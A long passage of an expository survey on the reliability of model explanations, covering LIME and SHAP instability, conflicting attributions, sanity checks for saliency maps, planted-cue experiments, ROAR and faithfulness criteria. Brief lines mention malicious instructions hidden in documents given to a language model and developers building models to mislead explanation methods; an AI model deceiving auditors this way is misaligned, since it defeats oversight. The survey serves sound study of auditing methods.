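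The order in which pixels are tested also has a large effect on the size of an explanation. For one traffic-sign network with 20 units, the order used by VeriX gave explanations of 737 pixels on average, while the best order gave 352. Both sets of explanations come with a proof, so a pixel's presence in a verified explanation doesn't show that the network needs it.

For tabular data, the region can cover all possible values, but then it includes combinations that no real person has. If every high-income customer of a bank also has high savings, the verifier will still keep "high savings" in the explanation because of a hypothetical applicant with high income and low savings. Someone could add rules to exclude impossible combinations, but the proof would then depend on those rules being right. Nobody has a complete set of such rules for photographs.

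Network size remains the main obstacle to verification. The largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested has 17 million parameters and was trained to be easier to verify. They describe such networks as small compared with those in many real applications. They also expect that text may require substantially different methods, because its inputs change word by word rather than gradually.

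## Conflicting explanations of the same prediction

When the loan model refuses an applicant with neither high income nor high savings, a verifier can prove two different sufficient reasons for the refusal, and the applicant gets whichever one it finds first. Explanations based on samples can also conflict. Sometimes this happens because each run draws different samples and so has a different error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. In other cases, two procedures estimate different quantities, and more samples only bring each result closer to the quantity that its procedure estimates.

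SHAP can produce both kinds of conflict for the approved applicant, who has high income and high savings. With "neither feature" as the baseline, two runs that draw only one order each may credit different features, although both would approach 0.5 for each feature with enough orders. But the exact values also depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
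| Income only | 0 | 1 |
| Savings only | 1 | 0 |

With the baseline "income only", revealing income changes nothing, because the baseline already includes it. Revealing savings raises the output from 0 to 1 in either order, so savings gets all the credit. With "savings only", income gets all the credit for the same reason. These values have no sampling error, because a program can evaluate all four coalitions. The attributions in every row add up to 1. The bank could tell the applicant that either income or savings was decisive, and support either statement with an exact calculation.

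### How much LIME varies between runs

*What does LIME really see in images?* proves that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. To get within ε of these values for an image with d superpixels and a kernel width of ν, it is enough to take a number of samples of the order of

d⁷ · exp(4/ν²) / ε²

up to a logarithmic factor and a factor for the size of the model's output. Doubling the number of superpixels multiplies this by at least 128, and narrowing the kernel from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. The bound in *GLIME*, which covers a slightly different version of LIME, grows at least sixteenfold with every added feature. These numbers of samples are sufficient but may be far more than necessary, so they don't show how noisy LIME is in practice.

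Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured the noise in LIME's explanations by running LIME 100 times on the same input and counting how often it selected each feature. Their artificial data had eight features. A known decision tree divided the inputs into six groups, and in each group a different formula with three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on these data and used LIME to select the three most important features for one input from each group.

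Different runs selected different features. LIME also tended to select the three features that the tree uses to form the groups, even where other features decided the label within the group. For one such input, Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the perturbations to a tenth of the default, and LIME then found the right three features. More runs at the default setting could not have done this, because LIME estimates a different quantity when the perturbations are spread more widely.

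The noise varied a lot between inputs. For a classifier of newsgroup posts about electronics and cryptography, all 100 runs on one message selected the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For another message, LIME selected mostly uninformative words, although the classifier was right on 92% of test messages.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They explained two high-risk cases 50 times each, and the runs consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. They call these explanations trustworthy because they are consistent. Consistency shows that there was little noise, but LIME can still favour the wrong features for a local question, as it did in the experiment with artificial data. The forest may also rely on race where COMPAS uses something correlated with race.

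### Stabilised versions of LIME

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same prediction of a random forest trained on breast-cancer data. Each run used 1,000 perturbations and selected five features. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order changed between runs.

Much of this instability comes from the Lasso, which adds features one at a time. At each step, it takes the feature that correlates most strongly with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. If two features have almost the same correlation, a small change in the sample can reverse their order, and this also affects the later steps. S-LIME therefore tests each choice before accepting it. Write ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ for the two highest correlations, n for the number of perturbations and s² for the variance that a single perturbation contributes to their difference. S-LIME accepts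 the leading feature if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z · √(2s²/n)

where Z is 1.645 for a 5% risk that a new run would reverse the order. The factor of 2 is there because the new run would have random error too. If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many perturbations it needs and starts again. For example, if the estimated risk is 20% after 1,000 perturbations, it needs about 3,800 to bring the risk down to 5%.

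S-LIME stabilises the selection of features but not the sizes of their coefficients. Its 5% risk also applies to each step, so the risks for five features can add up to 25%. When two features are equally important, no number of perturbations can separate them, so Zhou and colleagues limit the number, and at that limit the program picks whichever feature is ahead. This would happen in the loan model if a user asked for the single most important feature, because income and savings have equal coefficients. The choice between them would be arbitrary however long the program ran.

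BayesLIME, from *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), instead reports the uncertainty by giving each attribution a credible interval, such as a range that contains the true value with 95% probability. It also estimates how many perturbations the user needs. BayesSHAP does the same for Kernel SHAP. A wide interval is a reason not to rely on a ranking. But the interval applies only to the value defined by the chosen sampler and kernel. In the loan model, income's exact coefficient is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.9 with the narrow kernel. With enough samples, BayesLIME would give a narrow interval around either number, and the two intervals would not overlap.

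Several other variants make LIME more consistent by changing its inputs. *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene) reviews a number of them. DLIME removes the randomness by replacing random perturbations with the nearest cluster of training data, which can make it less accurate locally. BayLIME, which is not the same as BayesLIME, adds prior knowledge to the surrogate. Using the same prior in every run makes the results more alike, whether or not the prior is correct. GLIME builds the distance weights into the sampler. When it draws inputs in proportion to their weights, instead of weighting them afterwards, it estimates the same quantity with less noise because it uses fewer queries on inputs that hardly count.

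Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene tested explanations of classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. They drew perturbations from five distributions and found that the Beta and Pareto distributions often gave the most consistent explanations. However, changing the distribution changes the quantity being estimated, so a consistent explanation from Pareto perturbations is not a more precise estimate of what normally distributed perturbations would measure.

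### Rerunning SHAP on a fixed model

The largest rerun study here concerns SHAP. Hwang and colleagues kept the trained model and the input fixed and changed only the random seed for choosing 100 background rows. Five seeds gave five explanations of each prediction, and therefore ten pairs to compare. They did this for four datasets and five types of model, including two kinds of neural network, and compared the pairs in three ways:

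- The plain distance between the two lists of attributions measures how much the numbers changed.
- The top-three Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of features that both top-three lists contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. It is 0 for identical sets, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do.
- Rank-biased overlap compares the two rankings from the top down and gives more weight to the highest positions.

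Hwang and colleagues judge whether a difference is large by comparing it with differences between random explanations. For the plain distance, they divide a total of 0.4 at random among the features, giving most of it to the top third. For the rankings, they use the Mallows model, which slightly shuffles a common ranking. A ranking is less likely the more pairs of features it has out of order. They vary the settings of both models and use the lowest resulting value as the threshold.

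By plain distance, the explanations look stable: the share of pairs above the threshold rounds to 0% for every dataset and model. The rankings are much less stable. The table shows the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with randomly chosen background rows:

| Dataset | Features | Predictions | Pairs with different top three | Pairs with different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
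| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

For 67.7% of the predictions on the last dataset, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. Compress Then Explain, which chooses background rows that resemble the full dataset, only reduced this to 62.0%. In a separate test on heart-rhythm data with 278 features, the top three features differed in about 80% of pairs.

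The thresholds explain part of the contrast between distances and rankings. For the top three, the threshold is so low that any change in the set exceeds it, so these percentages count every change. For the plain distance with ten features, the threshold is about 0.125, based on the same total of 0.4 for every dataset. In Give Me Some Credit, only 6.7% of borrowers fall seriously behind, and predicted probabilities and attributions are often small. The explanations from random backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those that used all the training data. The ranking can still change because several features have nearly equal attributions. This matters a great deal if a bank's letter lists the top three reasons, but very little if the reader sees the numbers and knows their margin of error.

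Runs agree much less in some individual cases. For one German Credit applicant, whose predicted probability of being a bad risk was 94%, two of the five runs gave top-three lists with no feature in common. The attribution of the credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank from first to sixth. The number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs, whereas the median applicant in the same dataset had three features that were there in at least four.

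A confident prediction can also have an unstable explanation. Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several models gave less stable explanations for predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions for these predictions were small and close together.

Most of this instability behaves like noise. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows cut the disagreement to roughly zero.

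German Credit was an exception. For the neural networks, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed when random sampling or two other selection methods had used all the training rows. The dataset's 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, and Kernel SHAP used only 1,024 of them. The software's seed did not fully control which ones it drew, so the study can't separate the effects of the background rows and the coalitions on this dataset. On datasets with ten features or fewer, Kernel SHAP's budget covered every coalition, which makes the background the likelier cause. Hwang and colleagues still don't attribute all the variation to it, partly because they also tested permutation sampling and had not verified that they controlled its internal randomness.

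They also retrained models with different seeds, and on the two smaller datasets this usually changed the explanations more than a new background did. But such a change may be correct, because the retrained model is a different function. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) similarly finds that models of different types can make the same predictions but get different SHAP attributions.

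### Steadier backgrounds with different answers

Choosing background rows by k-means clustering gives much more consistent explanations than choosing them at random. K-means sorts the training data into groups, and the centre of each group becomes a background row, which Kernel SHAP weights by the size of the group. The centres hardly change between runs, so the attributions hardly change. But the centres are a summary of the data, so SHAP estimates a different quantity than it would using the actual rows.

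The bank's four past customers show how this can go wrong. Two have both features, one has only high savings, and one has neither. With two groups, K-means puts the first two customers in one and the other two in the other. The centre of the second group is 0 for income and 0.5 for savings, and the software in the study would round the 0.5 to a value that occurs in the data, here 0 or 1. If it rounds up, SHAP assigns 0.5 to income and 0 to savings in every run, whereas the exact values, calculated using all four customers, are 0.375 and 0.125. Random pairs of customers give results ranging from 0 for both features to 0.75 for income and 0.25 for savings, but these average out at the exact values.

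Hwang and colleagues found the same problem on the Give Me Some Credit dataset by comparing each method with SHAP on the full training data. For a decision tree, K-means gave a different top three features in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows and 16% for compress then explain. Across all models, the average distance from the full-data attributions was 0.026 to 0.051 for K-means, roughly three to eight times that for random rows. The tree result is the most reliable, because some neural network runs reconstructed different model outputs for the same inputs, which the choice of background can't cause.

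A user who judged the methods only by rerunning them would choose K-means. To detect the problem, the user has to calculate some explanations with the full background, or at least with a much larger random one. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs instead of one, with the range of each attribution and how often each feature reaches the top three. This shows how much the results vary between runs, but it can miss an unsuitable background that all the runs share.

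### Correlated features

Interventional and observational SHAP can conflict even with unlimited data, because they fill in unknown features differently. Herbinger and colleagues use a model that makes the difference easy to calculate:

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

Here x₁ and x₂ average zero and are independent of each other and of the other features. x₃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₄ follows a normal distribution with mean x₃ and standard deviation 1, so x₃ and x₄ are correlated. Take an input with x₁ = 0 and the other three features equal to 1. The output is 3, the average output is 0, and x₁ and x₂ get no credit in either version:

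| | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 2 |
| Observational | 1.62 | 1.38 |

The interventional attributions follow the weights in the formula, where x₄ has twice the weight of x₃. In the observational version, learning that x₃ is 1 also raises the expected value of x₄ from 0 to 1, so the expected output rises to 3. Learning that x₄ is 1 raises the expected value of x₃ only to 0.76 and the expected output to 2.76. The top feature is therefore x₄ in the interventional version and x₃ in the observational one, and both calculations are exact.

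The interventional values are useful for learning how the model combines its inputs, and the observational values for learning how much each feature reveals about the output. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the difference between the two depends only on how much knowing some features changes the probabilities of the others.

The observational version is still noisy. When Hwang and colleagues ran it five times on the diabetes data, the top feature differed in 5% to 6% of pairs, compared with 7% to 9% for the interventional version. The settings for the two versions differed too much to show that conditioning itself caused the improvement.

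### Looking for regions where explanations agree

GRANITE, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, divides the inputs into regions where different explanations agree. In their example, it would split the inputs by x₃. Among inputs with x₃ = 1, x₃ is constant, so it gets no credit in either version, and x₄ gets 2(x₄ − 1) in both. The two versions now agree, but for the input above, they give zero to both x₃ and x₄. The output for that input is average for its region, and the explanation doesn't show that x₃ helped to raise it from 0 to 3. Both versions now compare the input only with others in the same region, which answers a different question from either of the original two.

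The same approach works for interactions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so that the term 3x₁x₂ equals 3. Revealing x₁ before x₂ changes the expected output by 0, because x₂ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Revealing x₁ after x₂ changes it by 3. SHAP averages the two changes and gives x₁ the value 1.5. Among inputs with x₂ = 1, the term is 3x₁, and all three methods give x₁ the value 3.

For real data, GRANITE builds a decision tree whose splits reduce the average disagreement as much as possible. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals, with three types of model. When the aim was to remove the effect of interactions, a split between working days and other days helped a lot, because rentals peak at rush hour on the former and in the afternoon on the latter. The table gives the disagreement that remained on test data, as a percentage of the disagreement without any split:

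| Levels of splits | Due to correlated features | Due to interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–37% | 26–30% |
| 2 | 15–18% | 10–12% |
| 3 | 11–16% | 3–4% |

These comparisons use simpler measures than SHAP. For correlated features, they compare the interventional and observational effects of revealing one feature on its own. The percentages are averages, so two explanations can still differ for a particular hour. Three levels of splits can produce eight regions, and when effects change gradually, GRANITE may need too many regions for a user to understand. The experiments also reduced the two kinds of disagreement separately, so no single tree had to reduce both.

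### Measuring disagreement between methods

Conflicts between explanations are commonly called the disagreement problem, a name introduced by Krishna and colleagues. According to Thackshanaramana, they applied LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods to the same trained model, found that the attributions differed substantially, and concluded that practitioners cannot reliably resolve such conflicts. Their measures include feature agreement, which is the overlap between two lists of top features, and rank agreement, which also considers the features' positions in the lists. Hwang and colleagues based their top-three and ranking measures on these two.

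Whether two explanations appear to conflict can depend on the measure used to compare them. In the example with correlated features, both versions of SHAP have x₃ and x₄ as their top two features, so feature agreement for the top two is perfect. But the order is reversed, so neither feature has the same position in both lists, and feature agreement for the top feature alone is zero. The difference matters to someone who has to state the main reason for a prediction, but not to someone who only needs to know which features to check.

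Comparing one run of LIME with one run of SHAP also mixes sampling noise with the difference between the quantities they estimate. If SHAP's top three features change in 49% of its own reruns, a different top three from LIME is weak evidence that the methods disagree. A fairer test is to run each method several times and check whether results differ clearly more between methods than within each one. If they do, more samples will not resolve the disagreement, and the user has to decide which quantity is relevant.

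### Reasons that hold only in the sample

Rules and sufficient reasons make stronger claims than attributions, so conflicts between them are more serious. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, study explanations that only have to hold for a given sample of inputs. They use a classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two features is 1:

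| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the sample contains only A and B. "Feature 2 is 0" then explains the class of A, because every input in the sample with that value has the same class as A. Adding C invalidates this explanation, since C also has feature 2 equal to 0 but belongs to class 1. Across all four inputs, only the values of both features together determine the class of A. Two people who explain A from different samples can therefore get different reasons even if both calculate correctly.

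One might hope to avoid such conflicts with a careful method for choosing reasons. Amgoud and colleagues prove that there are limits to this. They consider methods whose explanations consist of feature values of the input itself, and they show that no such method can have all of these properties for every sample:

- Existence: every input in the sample gets an explanation.
- Minimality: no explanation contains a feature value that the sample shows to be unnecessary.
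- Global consistency: explanations for different classes never both apply to one possible input, even if that input isn't in the sample.

A classifier correctly puts an antelope, a crow and a frog in three different classes. The antelope gives milk and has no feathers, the crow has feathers and gives no milk, and the frog neither gives milk nor has feathers. "No feathers" can't be the reason for classing the antelope as a mammal, because the frog has no feathers either, so the only minimal reason is "gives milk". In the same way, the only minimal reason for classing the crow as a bird is "has feathers". But an animal that gave milk and had feathers would match both reasons, and the classifier cannot call it both a mammal and a bird.

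Longer explanations can avoid the contradiction. The explanations "gives milk and has no feathers" and "has feathers and gives no milk" never apply to the same animal, but they are no longer minimal. On a real dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each, one such consistent method needed 14 features to explain why an antelope is a mammal, which is hardly more useful than listing all 16. A method can instead keep its explanations both minimal and consistent by refusing to explain some inputs.

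One can also fit a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on the whole sample and take sufficient reasons from the tree. These reasons are always consistent with each other, but they depend on the choice of tree. A tree that tests for milk first would class a feathered animal that gives milk as a mammal, while a tree that tests for feathers first could class it as a bird. Both trees fit the sample perfectly, but neither shows how the classifier itself would class this animal.

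The difficulty comes from using only a sample of inputs. If a method uses every possible input, minimal sufficient reasons always exist and never contradict each other across classes. But checking a reason against every possible input is a hard problem that verifiers can solve only for small networks, whereas checking it against a sample takes time proportional to the number of sampled inputs times the number of features.

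### Does a conflict mean that one explanation is wrong?

When explanations conflict because of sampling noise, they are estimates of one exact value, so they can't all be close to it. If the exact attribution to income is 0.5, for example, and one run estimates 1 and another 0, both are wrong. The right remedy is to take more samples or report an interval that shows the uncertainty, except when two features are tied, because any ranking between them is arbitrary.

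Exact attributions that measure different quantities don't contradict each other. The loan applicant's savings made the difference compared with someone who has only high income, and their income made the difference compared with someone who has only high savings. These statements seem to conflict only if the bank leaves out the comparison, or baseline, and says "savings mattered most". Arguably, this makes explanations too easy to defend, because almost any attribution is correct for some baseline. A bank that wanted to draw attention away from income could calculate several explanations and publish the one that uses the high-income baseline. To guard against this, applicants could ask the bank to fix the baseline in advance and justify it by what the applicants want to know. For instance, an approved applicant who asks what savings contributed could reasonably be compared with someone who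 was refused only for lack of savings.

A conflict between two universal claims gives an auditor a useful input to test. "Every animal that gives milk is a mammal" and "every animal with feathers is a bird" can't both be true of a classifier that accepts an animal with both features as input, so at least one of them is false. A single query on such an animal shows which claim fails, or that both do. Two conflicting attributions rarely identify such a test, because many different models could have produced either of them.

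## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Rerunning an explanation can show that it is noisy, and comparing methods can show that they disagree, but neither shows which explanation is right. Anyone can check an explanation of the loan model against the four-row table. Nobody has such a table for a large trained network, so researchers create cases where they know part of the network's behaviour. They run the network on the inputs a question is about, replace its weights with random numbers so its behaviour must change, or train it on data with a planted cue. They then check whether the explanation leads to the right answer.

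### Comparing attributions with measured behaviour

The theorem that complete and linear attributions can be no better than guessing is about worst-case networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks they had trained in the usual way. They used five tables of data (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained each network's outputs on the same 20 test cases.

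To establish the right answer for a feature, the researchers made 20 copies of the test case that differed only in that feature, varying it by up to 10% of its full spread in either direction. If the network's average output was higher for the ten copies with the higher values than for the other ten, the right advice for someone who wanted a higher output was to raise the feature. They counted the network as sensitive to the feature if its output varied more across the copies than in 80% of a comparison group.

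A user who has only the attribution needs a cut-off, such as "raise the feature if its attribution is above 0.1". Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 cut-offs for each question. A cut-off is no better than guessing if it selects the same share, say 60%, of the features the user should raise and of those the user should lower.

By this standard, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated gradients generally did worse with average values as the baseline than with each feature's lowest value, but a user could not have known this in advance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tables and no better on others. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tables were simple enough for a local slope to be a good guide.

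The image results are weaker evidence against saliency maps than they seem, because each pixel counted as a separate feature and people rarely ask what a single pixel does. A map can mark the right region even if its value for one pixel is useless. LIME also had to fit at least 784 coefficients to 100 samples, and the SHAP software masked groups of pixels instead of single ones. But the plain gradient has no sampling error and did no better, so sampling error can't fully explain the poor results.

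The results for tables show that explanations can mislead even when the network isn't contrived, at least for these datasets and questions. Because the results are averages, they don't show whether a particular attribution is wrong. The measured truth is also incomplete, because the 20 copies leave gaps between them and don't show what happens when two features change together.

### Querying the network instead

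In these experiments, finding the right answer took fewer queries than producing an explanation. It took 20 queries per feature, or 200 for a table with ten features. SHAP used 500 coalitions and 100 background rows, which can mean 50,000 queries for one explanation.

This cost favours the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They also work out how often randomly chosen queries detect a change. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of a feature, and somewhere within a range of width δ it differs from its original value by at least ε. It must then differ from that value, if only slightly, over a stretch about 2ε/L wide, unless the largest difference lies near the end of the range. A random query lands in this stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so n queries detect the change with probability

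1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a single query succeeds 40% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds 92% of the time. If the network ignores the feature, every query returns the original output, so there are no false alarms.

For a watermark of ten pixels that may change together, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so detecting it takes roughly 20,000 queries. The guarantee also fails if the network's output changes faster than L allows.

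### Randomising the network

Researchers can also test an explanation method by destroying what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

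Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, so these methods passed. Guided Backprop failed, because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. It is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the way back through the network, which gives crisp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, failed too. The maps from both methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sudden changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Since objects have edges, such a picture looks like a plausible explanation.

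Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird in a photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But when the comparison kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation between the old and new ones fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value or its distance from the baseline, so the shape of the image stays in the map whatever the weights are.

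Later papers disputed what a failure means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when a picture contains only one centred object, trained and untrained networks may both respond to it, so their maps can look alike even if the method depends on the weights. They combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into single images and trained a network to name only the item from a chosen group of classes. In their examples, the untrained network's maps highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso. This held for both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failed test does not show that a method ignores the weights in general.

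Passing the randomisation test proves even less, because a map of pure random noise can pass it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that such maps score extremely well, since two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity. This gives noisy methods such as the plain gradient an advantage. An accurate map should also stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should be blank in the maps from before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images to see which mattered to the network, Guided Backprop did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation tests.

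Researchers still use the test on newer models. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, respond to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, a vision transformer that the paper introduces. The maps changed greatly, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, because a map of random noise would also have changed. Passing the test shows at most that the map depends on the weights, not what the network would output for any other image.

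### Planted cues

To test whether an explanation can expose a particular fault, researchers build that fault into the network. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children in one age group, so that a network trained to judge bone age could use the tag instead of the bones. They also planted stripes and blurred backgrounds, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

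The researchers first checked that each network relied on its cue. They added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to the linked class and counted how many switched to that class. They classified a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

An ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would mark the tag and nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues compared the actual maps with this ideal, using an index of visual similarity on which they consider 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high:

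| Images with a tag | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, network relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag whether or not the network relies on it. For dogs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better in the normal network than in the one that relied on it. A radiologist who sees the tag marked therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. When the cue was a blurred background, every method did poorly at revealing it.

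The methods are even less helpful when the user doesn't suspect a cue and applies them only to X-rays without a tag. A map of such an X-ray can't highlight the tag, and covering parts of the image can't show what adding a tag would do. The map might still look odd enough to raise suspicion, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of the two kinds of network on clean hand X-rays. The similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backprop, whose maps would therefore give almost no warning, and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. They conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown tag. The other methods' maps did differ more between the networks, but a user normally has just one network and no normal copy to compare it with, and two separately trained networks can have different maps for other reasons.

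Adding the tag to a clean X-ray and running the network would expose the fault directly, as it did when Adebayo and colleagues checked their networks, but only someone who had already thought of the tag would know to run this test.

Other studies use the same design. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built an early benchmark by training models so that some features were known to matter more than others. Some methods were more likely than others to credit features that mattered little. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) altered datasets so that the correct attributions were known. If the original features can't predict the altered labels, a network that still predicts them well must be using a planted feature. They found several deficiencies in saliency maps, in the attention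 weights of text models and in rationales, which are passages selected as the reason for a prediction. According to Adebayo and colleagues, these tests also found attributions ineffective for cues that are not visible.

A cue planted for a language model can be easier to find. ContextCite nearly always found malicious instructions hidden in documents, but these were part of the input being explained, so deleting them could show their effect. Such results may not hold for other cues. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study of text classifiers in which a method's success depended on the task, the cue and the dataset.

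Planted cues are usually strong and simple, since the experiment needs a network that clearly relies on them. A method's success in finding a planted tag is statistical evidence that it can find similar cues, but little evidence that it can find a weak cue that combines several features. Developers can also build models to mislead these explanation methods, so an auditor can't rely on good results from honestly trained networks when the developer may be dishonest.

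### Deleting features and retraining

When no cues have been planted, researchers often judge an explanation by deletion. They remove the features it ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. Deletion can be applied to any network, but a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) warns that the output may change because the image is unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Binder and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by filling the gaps with patches from a blurred copy of the image.

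*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) goes further with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of each image by the attributions from one method.
2. Remove a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels from each image.
3. Train new networks on the altered images, five times to allow for randomness in training.
4. Measure their accuracy, then repeat the process with a larger share.

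The new networks were trained on images with gaps, so unfamiliarity with gaps no longer explains a fall in accuracy. In a check on artificial data, accuracy stayed level while the procedure removed the first 75% of the inputs, which were uninformative, and fell once it began to remove informative features.

The Fine-Grained paper ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, Guided Backprop or a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Accuracy fell sooner with Grad-CAM, whose maps are much coarser. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but matched it once its maps were smoothed.

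That last result is suspicious, because smoothing a finished map can't add information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, persistently favour blurry maps. A likely reason is that when scattered pixels are removed, a new network can recover much of the picture from their neighbours, whereas following a blurry map removes whole patches.

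*GANMEX* (2020) also points out that, because of retraining, ROAR measures a series of new networks instead of the one being explained, so it mainly shows which features are informative in the dataset. Suppose income and savings are always equal in a bank's data, and the bank's network uses only income. An explanation that credits only income is correct. But if ROAR removes income, the new network can use savings and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation scores as badly as one that picked a useless feature. The ROAR paper notes that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

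### Criteria that rank explanations differently

Many other tests keep the network fixed and compare its output for the original input with its output for altered ones. They are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight such criteria, including these:

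- Infidelity uses the attributions to predict how the output changes when features change, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the output when only the selected features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the selected features are removed. Higher is better.

They prove that these criteria can contradict each other, using a model with four yes/no features. With all four present, the output is 20. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The table compares three explanations of this output, with infidelity measured on single removals and the other criteria on each explanation's top two features:

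| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one criterion. The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature. But keeping only features 1 and 2 gives an output of 1, while keeping only features 2 and 3 gives 7. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output most, because it leaves only features 1 and 2.

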